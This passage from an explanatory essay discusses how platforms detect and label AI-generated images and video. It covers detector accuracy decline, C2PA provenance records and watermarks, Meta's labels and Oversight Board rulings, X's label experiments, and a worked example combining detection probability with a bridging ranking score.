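Detectors also lose accuracy as image generators improve. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of AI-generated images recognized by RINE, one of the specialized detectors, fell from 75% to 39%. The share for Gemma 3, the general model that caught the most fakes, fell from 82% to 62%. The rate of false alarms hardly changed. The researchers used the systems as released, without retraining them on recent fakes. A current model might do better, but the decline means that a platform has to keep updating its detector and can't assume that a score on last year's images will hold for today's.

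### Records of origin and watermarks

A platform doesn't have to guess whether a picture is AI-generated if the file carries a record of its origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a standard for Content Credentials, which are metadata that list where a file came from and how it has been edited. If an AI tool writes such a record, a platform can read it and label the file. An invisible watermark can also mark a file's origin, and because it is part of the image or sound itself, it can survive when someone removes the metadata.

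Credentials and watermarks both depend on the toolmaker's cooperation. In its March decision, the Board noted that not every AI tool attaches metadata and that users can easily remove it. Even Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, reportedly attached credentials to only some of its own AI tools' output. The Board asked Meta to add both credentials and watermarks when content is created. That would help with fakes made on Meta's tools, but someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds neither.

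A missing provenance record shows very little, because an old photograph, a screenshot and a fake whose record was carefully removed all lack one. A record can also mislead. In 2024, Meta put "Made with AI" labels on barely altered photographs because some Photoshop tools triggered the tag even when 99% of the image was untouched, PetaPixel reported in *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Meta changed the wording to "AI Info", but the vaguer label gives readers less information.

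Records of origin help less against the most common kind of misleading picture, a real one with a false caption. If a picture of a 2019 flood is captioned as today's, a credential could correctly confirm that a camera took it, but readers would discover the deception only if the record included the date and they checked it. Material that mixes real and fabricated content is also difficult. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes a real news interview that someone altered so that a volunteer for a women's health campaign appears to hold an official post and give advice she never gave. Much of the video was authentic, but software had added the deceptive parts.

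The person in a video is sometimes the best witness to whether it is real. In March 2026, YouTube gave a pilot group of politicians, officials and journalists a tool that finds AI-generated uses of their likeness, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta told by Oversight Board better moderation is needed for AI-generated deepfakes* (2026). YouTube then decides whether to remove the video. The Scottish councillor knew what she had said, which gave her evidence that no crowd of raters could supply. But an official who was really filmed shoving a poll worker could also complain, and would have a strong reason to lie, so a platform still has to check the complaint.

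### Labels and their limits

Labels make this evidence visible to readers. The March decision concerned a June 2025 Facebook video presented as footage of devastation in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video came from a page with 161,000 followers that posed as a news source, and received more than 700,000 views. Several commenters pointed out that it was AI-generated, and six users reported it nine times. Meta's software queued it for outside fact-checkers the same day, but none reviewed it.

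At the time, Meta had three labels, each with a weakness that this case exposed:

- "AI Info" appeared automatically only on still images that carried suitable metadata. Video and audio needed the person posting to disclose the use of AI, which a deceiver would not do.
- "High Risk" applied to altered media that could seriously mislead the public about something important. Only Meta's in-house policy staff could add it, and nobody had passed the Haifa video to them.
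- "High Risk AI" had the same requirements, plus reliable signs that AI had made or altered the media.

The Board ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label. None of the labels would have moved the video down the feed, though. A person who tried to reshare it would only have seen a warning. Some Board members argued that posts with such a label should also be demoted or removed from recommendations.

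Matching copies might have worked faster than judging each one. Agence France-Presse, one of the fact-checkers, had identified a nearly identical video as AI-generated, but the Oversight Board thought that text laid over the Facebook version might have stopped Meta's software from applying that finding to it. The Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* describes a similar failure with a manipulated protest video in the Philippines, which closely resembled material fact-checkers had already reviewed.

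In the councillor's case, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video in September 2026 because it contained hate speech against refugees. Most members thought the video's falsity alone justified only a "High Risk AI" label. One minority preferred the milder "AI Info" label, and another wanted removal because Meta applies so few labels in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board made nine recommendations across this case and the campaigner's, and gave Meta 60 days to respond.

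Even where labels exist, it is hard to measure how many AI-generated posts carry them. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts labelled posts only when someone has seen or clicked the label, and that count cannot show how many other posts went unlabelled. Readers who come to rely on labels might mistake unlabelled deepfakes for real posts, and most of the deepfakes in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample were unlabelled.

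X is trying to label more posts by automating the process. On 10 November 2026, its head of brand safety showed examples of labels that explain why X's software flagged a post and how the creator used AI. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, creators can dispute a label, and X can use their feedback to train the system. The explanations should help photographers whose pictures X has wrongly flagged. They may also help people who make fakes by showing them which feature gave the image away, and those people have a reason to dispute correct labels. X has not published error rates for the test, and Hutchinson warns that false alarms could annoy creators.

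### Adding origin evidence to a bridging score

Meta went further on 2 December 2026 by tying reach to labelling. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that Facebook and Instagram now require labels on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. Images were previously exempt. If Meta detects an unlabelled post, it limits the post's reach and notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. Accounts that keep breaking the rule are no longer recommended to new people.

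The rule penalizes failure to disclose, whatever the content, so if the page with the fake rescue adds a label, the video becomes eligible for recommendation again. The rule also applies only to what Meta can detect. Because Meta's feeds rank by engagement, the first results will not show how such a penalty works alongside a bridging score.

One simple way to combine them is to estimate the probability *p* that a post passes off fabricated material as real, and use

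combined score = lower approval rate × (1 − *p*).

Suppose one video in ten is such a fake, and a detector flags 55% of fakes and 15% of genuine videos. A flag multiplies the odds that a video is fake, initially 1 to 9, by 55 ÷ 15, which raises *p* from 10% to 29%. If the rescue video is flagged, its score falls from 85% to 60%, still above the 52% of the honest school-by-school account in the earlier example.

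Now suppose that a member of staff contacts the fire service, which has no record of the rescue. If the fire service has no record of 80% of fake rescues and 5% of genuine ones, the odds rise another sixteenfold, *p* reaches 87%, and the score drops to 11%. The platform needs this second check, and it must fail for different reasons from the first. Two detectors trained on the same old images would mostly make the same mistakes. Chrysidis and colleagues give examples in which specialized detectors and general models erred on different pictures. The specialized detectors missed a clean image of the pope with a rainbow flag, which the general models flagged as implausible. The specialized detectors correctly found signs of AI generation in a plausible scene with Joe Biden, which the general models accepted.

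No one can verify every video by calling the fire service. A platform could instead limit a post to, say, 50,000 views until someone has checked it. This would suit pleasing fakes, which do harm only if the ranking shows them to a large audience. It would also delay genuine rescue footage during emergencies, when people most need to see real video quickly.

In a notes system, evidence of a post's origin can replace some of the agreement required between groups. If the fake insult carries a record from the AI tool that made it, the platform can label it even if Group B's voters reject the note. The note is still useful because the label doesn't explain that the councillor was abroad. Someone could abuse the labelling by running a genuine clip through an AI editor and citing the new record as proof that the clip is fake, so the platform would have to check for an earlier copy without that record.

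The formula cannot raise the genuine footage of the poll worker above a combined score of 10%, even if a verified camera record brings *p* down to zero, because Group B still dislikes the clip. The platform could give verified recordings a minimum score, such as 40%, so that one side's disapproval cannot bury them. But a real clip of a councillor's clumsy joke, posted with a caption meant to enrage people, would qualify for the same protection. A record of origin can confirm that a camera captured the joke, but it cannot help the platform tell outrage-bait from evidence of wrongdoing.
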